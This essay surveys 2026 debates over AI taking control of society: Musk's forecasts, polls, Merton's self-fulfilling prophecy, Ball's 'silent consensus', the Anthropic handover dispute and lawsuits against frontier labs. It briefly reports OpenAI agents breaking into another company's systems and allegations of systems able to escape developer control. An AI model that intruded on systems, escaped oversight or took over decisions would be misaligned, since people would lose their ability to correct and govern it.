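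An experiment by Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons, published in 2012, bears more directly on inevitability. They told participants that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some read that the change would definitely happen, and others that it would very probably happen. Compared with people who read nothing about its chances, those who read that it was certain liked the lower limits more, and those who read that it was very probable liked them less. People seem to accept a restriction when they cannot escape it but resent it when they might still avoid it.

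If the same is true of AI, a small difference in wording could have a large effect. The Economist's title for its clip of Musk, which turned his "unlikely" into a flat prediction, might lead people to accept machine control when his own words would lead them to resist it. But a speed limit is a minor loss, and people may not accept losing control of their society so easily. The finding might also apply to Musk, who became more cheerful about machine control after he decided it was certain.

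### The speaker's politics

People judge a message partly by who delivers it. In experiments from 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to assess welfare policies. When he told them which party supported a policy, they followed their own party, even if it was far more generous or far stricter than they would normally have liked. They also tended to deny that the party's position had influenced them.

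Musk campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024 and worked in his administration, and there is evidence that his politics affect how people respond to his products. Kenneth Gillingham and three other Yale economists estimated in 2025 that Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 without his partisan activities. This effect may not extend to his forecasts about AI, because believing a forecast is more private than owning a car.

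In mid-2025, Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. If many people had formed their opinion of AI by accepting or rejecting what Musk says, the parties would probably have differed more. But the survey did not ask about him, and most people may not connect their worries about AI with him.

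A fairly simple experiment could separate Musk's influence from that of his message. Researchers would show participants the statement that humans will probably lose control within ten years, attributing it to Musk for some and to an unnamed engineer for others. Half of each group would also read that nobody can prevent this, and the other half that governments still can. All participants would then say whether they support regulation and whether they think it would work. The second question matters because people who want a rule may not campaign for it if it seems hopeless.

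### What polls show

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. During those months, ChatGPT spread, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Musk signed the pause letter and launched xAI, so the poll results cannot show whether any one of these caused the rise. The figure was still 50% in June 2025.

Fear of extinction changed even less. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In mid-2025, the figure was 43%. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for such caution and chose the questions,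 but wording alone would not easily explain so wide a gap.

Opposition to AI in 2026 also had more practical causes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community and 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs. *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* (Conti, 2026) mentions a theory that the public dislikes AI because the industry's leaders are bad at public relations. The worry about electricity suggests that at least some of the opposition would exist even if Musk and his rivals had never mentioned superintelligence.

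These surveys ask whether people are worried about AI and what they would allow, while Musk's recent statements are mainly about who will be in charge. A person could fear extinction and want strict rules but still assume that humans will stay in control.

### How a forecast can make itself true

In a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", the sociologist Robert Merton described how a belief that is false at first can become true because people act on it. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear a false rumour that it is about to fail. They hurry to withdraw their savings, but the bank has lent most of the money out and cannot get it back in a day. It fails, and the customers conclude that the rumour was right.

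A similar process could operate in AI:

1. People who fund, build or regulate AI come to believe that machines will end up in charge whatever anyone does.
2. An investor decides to back whoever will get there first, an engineer decides that refusing a job would change nothing, and an official decides that a strict law would only help another country.
3. Money and talented people flow into making AI more capable, while fewer people work on keeping it under control and governments postpone rules.
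4. AI becomes powerful before anyone knows how to control it.
5. People lose control, and the original forecast looks accurate.

The second step has already happened at least twice. Altman reasoned this way when he proposed OpenAI in 2015, as did Musk when he launched xAI in 2023, and each added a competitor to the race. In this mechanism, the beliefs of a few thousand people at AI companies, investment funds and ministries matter more than those of the 5.61 million, and Musk's reported appeal to Cursor's staff to build AI first may have mattered more than the bootloader post.

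Officials could also give up on regulating AI, because a law against something unavoidable seems a waste of effort, burdens companies and is a political risk for whoever proposes it. Musk became fatalistic in 2018 but supported the California bill in 2024, which shows that someone can expect people to lose control of AI and still ask for rules.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, which Merton called a suicidal prophecy. If a city warns that its reservoir will be empty by August, residents may save enough water to keep it from running dry. A prediction that machines will take charge could likewise lead voters to demand limits that nobody would otherwise have imposed. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI, because they fear it feeds a public backlash. As an example of the backlash, Mills quotes Wes Moore,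 the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, who said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

The same statement can discourage engineers and anger voters, and its overall effect depends on which group has more power over the outcome.

Merton did not think that better information was enough to stop a bank run. Even a customer who knows the bank is sound has to join the queue if the others are going to empty the bank. In his account, runs became rare in the United States after the government insured deposits, because customers who heard a rumour no longer had a reason to withdraw their money. Similarly, under an enforceable agreement to slow down, AI developers could still believe that superintelligence is coming but would no longer lose by waiting.

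### "The manufacture of inevitability"

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, accuses the AI industry of "the manufacture of inevitability", which is close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. He argues that investors put money into AI because superintelligence seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments hold back to avoid handicapping their own firms. In his account, other kinds of AI research then run short of money and people, and the prediction comes true because it attracted the resources.

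He says Musk warns of an apocalypse while founding companies that bring it closer, and calls this "politics masked as predictions". In his view, executives who say nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us". He thinks such talk produces learned helplessness, a sense that ordinary people cannot shape technology and must leave it to engineers.

*Recursive Power* (2023) gives some support to the link between predictions about AI and investment. It uses the label "Musk's demon", after his 2014 remark at MIT, for the view that today's AI is the key to superintelligence and therefore to humanity's future. It treats this view as both a way of framing debates and a practical guide to investment, and uses Musk's funding of OpenAI as the example.

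A forecast can be accurate no matter who makes it or what they gain from it. A roofer who predicts a storm will sell more repairs if people believe him, but that does not affect whether the storm comes. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. That record was a good reason for doubt while AI kept falling short, but it is a weaker one now that an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Investors have also seen products that work, so they are not responding to predictions alone.

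O'Sullivan's claims about regulation are also hard to reconcile. He argues that talk of superintelligence serves companies that want minimal regulation, but he also complains that it led governments to concentrate on the most powerful future models. His example is a 2023 American executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, that placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models, the same companies whose leaders had been giving the warnings. He could answer that these rules distracted governments from surveillance and working conditions. That is a fair complaint about priorities, but it would still mean that the warnings did not prevent regulation.

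O'Sullivan's argument is strongest against the claim that machines must govern. A single country may be unable to prevent the invention of superintelligence, but its parliament still decides whether an AI system may set its budget or sentence its criminals. O'Sullivan wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over contentious uses of AI, developers who have to prove safety before release, and international limits on the most dangerous research. He adds that none of this depends on whether superintelligence ever arrives. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave those decisions open, at least until a takeover removed the people making them.

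### The bootloader post as a provocation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the bootloader post the day it appeared, calling it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". That reads more into the post than Musk wrote. In the copy that Torres reproduced, Marcus's reply had 31,300 views, about one for every 180 views of Musk's post, so most people who saw the post probably did not see this criticism.

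Torres used the post to raise a different problem, arguing that people who imagine a future under benevolent machines have not thought about how the world would get from human rule to machine rule. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and Torres says about 8.3 billion of them do not want superintelligence to take over. The figure is exaggerated for effect, since the essay is about people who do want it, but the same problem would arise with a much smaller majority. If most people refuse, someone has to persuade, deceive or overpower them. In the essay's title, Torres asks whether the singularity, the point at which AI outgrows human understanding, would foment war. Torres presents war as something that might happen and advocates nothing beyond debate and persuasion.

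This objection is more to Musk's cheerfulness than to his forecast. His picture of people as contented Labradors leaves out the years in which they learn that they will become like pets.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, used Musk's statements to challenge two other users. In his post of 10 October, he told them what Musk had recently claimed, including that humanity was a bootloader for a successor species, and asked, "do you believe he is right?"

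### Ball and the silent consensus

Twelve days later, Ball gave a lecture at Harvard on what he calls the silent consensus, a belief he thinks most of the industry holds without discussing it. The belief is that machines will inevitably replace humans as the force that runs society, first by surpassing human intelligence and then by taking over more and more of the work of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people do not agree it is good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable".

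Musk holds the forecast that Ball describes, but he has stated it openly to The Economist, to podcast hosts and reportedly to his own staff. He also treats the outcome as possibly welcome, whereas Ball's typical believer is resigned to it.

Ball told his audience that he despised the consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". As evidence against it, he said that a believer who had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago would probably have predicted far more unemployment and a much greater loss of human influence than have occurred. Institutions seem to absorb powerful technology more slowly than the forecasts assume.

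This is a reasonable point, but Ball had to guess what the believers would have said. His argument would be stronger if he compared dated predictions with what happened. Displacement has been slow so far, but it could still speed up, because companies need time to reorganise around a new technology and much of the recent acceleration in AI dates only from the summer of 2026. Musk's timetable runs into the 2030s, so employment in October 2026 does little to test it. The evidence does count against the assumption that people are displaced as soon as a machine can do their work.

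Ball conceded that he may be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, society might have to abandon many of the basic principles of liberalism. This concession is useful because anyone could observe the development that would change his mind. That development is also close to the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe in their account of gradual disempowerment.

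OpenAI published a version of the lecture on 18 November as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's. At Harvard, Ball complained that the industry lacked "a positive vision for our institutional future". He wants people to use AI to extend their abilities. His employer, OpenAI, sells tools for doing so, which gives it a commercial reason to like his message but does not weaken his argument about jobs.

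### How common the belief is

Ball's claim that there is a consensus rests largely on his own experience of the industry. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) adds a newcomer's account. Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo described a conversation with a man who was building AI at one of the big laboratories. The man expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, "which we cannot stop at this point". He also thought it much better than everybody dying.

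His reasoning is nearly the same as Musk's, though he is less enthusiastic. It shows how believing that machine control is inevitable can lower a person's standards. Someone who no longer considers the possibility that people might stay in charge can see permanent rule by a kind machine as a good result, because it is better than extinction.

Teslo found that many people in San Francisco consider such a handover one of the better futures. She cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who would prompt an AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. In 2023, Alexander criticised Musk's plan for a curious AI because nobody could correct it afterwards. His own version puts the testing first, but if the test wrongly showed that the AI was aligned, nobody could correct that AI either. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent,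 and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

Teslo also rejects the claim that this is "marketing hype" and insists that people sincerely hold the belief. This partly answers O'Sullivan, but a sincere belief can be just as self-fulfilling as a cynical one, as in Merton's story, where the customers who ruin the bank are sincere. Teslo adds that working close to a technology does not make people especially good at predicting its effect on society.

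Scholars outside the industry are further from agreement. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers for the assumptions behind predictions of existential risk from AI, and call the idea that AI could surpass humans' ability to control it highly contested. There could still be a consensus in San Francisco, but nobody has counted how many AI developers hold the view that Ball attributes to them.

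### The dispute of November 2026

On 22 November, days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had objected to the idea earlier that month, calling it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if the price is their say over what happens next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports both remarks.

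Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills reported on 25 November that they were criticizing a view common inside the company. According to people familiar with its internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. They argue that people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer, and that likewise, once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

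Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei said society would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In 2024 he suggested an economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, possibly on principles derived from human values. A company slide from several years ago, made public through a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills notes that Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

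Anthropic disputed this account. A spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had argued for human control of AI in many public remarks and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied at length on X the same day. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up its self-determination, or the legitimacy of its government, to become safer or more efficient. Castro recounts that Amodei compared the question to the old argument for autocracy and said faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government.

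Amodei also accused the reporting of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The first would be "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Amodei described his view of the second as mixed. He accepted that society might have to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to job losses. He also thought it might need limits on AI that builds its own successors, and did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously.

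Amodei then criticized unnamed rivals for repeating phrases such as "human control and agency" while building the same kind of products. He called this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report and had covered Anthropic's response at length.

The allegation and the denial are partly about different people. Mills attributed the consensus to "some employees", without giving a number, while Amodei spoke for himself, so his denial can be true even if many of his staff favour a handover. The headline's phrase, "surrendering free will", is also much stronger than the view described in the article, which was that people should give superintelligent systems some decision-making power. However, The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most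 of those fit his distinction because they concern particular tasks, but an AI that distributes a society's resources would come very close to governing.

The distinction between governing and completing tasks is also less clear than it sounds, because a country could hand over control through thousands of separate tasks, without voting to do so or surrendering anything on a particular day. Amodei's willingness to slow down some uses suggests that he sees part of this problem. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, described the outcome to avoid as a world in which "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

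Musk reposted Amodei's statement with one word, "Interesting." His view differs from those of the other four men mainly because he answers a different question.

| | Will machines end up in charge? | Should people let them? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | Probably, perhaps within ten years | He sees no way to prevent it and could accept it if the machines have good values |
| Ball | Not inevitable, though he may be wrong | No |
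| Wang | No forecast in his post | No |
| Altman | Warns that people could lose control of AI's decisions | No |
| Amodei | Warns that AI could advance faster than people can control | Not to govern; for single tasks it depends |

Wang's rejection of a handover is a statement about values, so Musk could agree with it and still expect a handover to happen. Of the four, only Ball offers evidence against Musk's forecast. Public rejection may still affect whether a handover happens. If the heads of rival companies publicly commit to keeping people in charge, employees and governments can hold them to it. It is harder to hold an executive to that if he has said all along that people won't be in charge.

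### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit organisations asked a court in San Francisco to stop the development of the most advanced AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI as the other plaintiffs. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, including OpenAI's foundation and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs begin with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and say OpenAI took days to discover it.

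California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege five such practices, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance.

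The advocacy groups suing AI companies write that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups point to the companies' acknowledgements that AI could someday destroy humanity. Bot Mutiny identifies two of the quotations. Altman said in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", adding that great companies would appear in the meantime, and Amodei in 2025 estimated a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

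Neither account identifies a quotation from Musk in the complaint. Swenson quotes Musk's 2023 warning to Fox News about the destruction of civilisation, but as background rather than as part of the plaintiffs' case. The phrase "could kill us all" matches what Musk told the jury in April, but it is too common to show that the plaintiffs took it from him. Musk may still appear elsewhere in the filing, and his company is a defendant.

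Such quotations help the plaintiffs because a company can hardly dismiss a danger as fantasy if its own chief executive has described it. They are much weaker evidence that a particular model is unsafe or a particular practice unlawful. Altman was half joking, and Amodei used his percentage to express a degree of worry, as Musk did with his figures. No defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled when Bot Mutiny published its account on 13 November.

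The suit could also make executives less candid. If plaintiffs can use every warning against the company, lawyers have a reason to advise against giving any, and the public would then learn less about what developers fear. Musk told The Economist that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. This fatalism would also be awkward in court, because a judge could order SpaceX to stop its own work regardless of whether the rest of the world would follow.

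SpaceX already faced a suit with the opposite complaint. In September, AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow AI down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Musk says that nobody can stop AI, but he had endorsed Amodei's essay only days earlier, so SpaceX now has to defend itself against the charge of helping to slow it. The plaintiffs object to the companies settling the pace among themselves, not to their asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).
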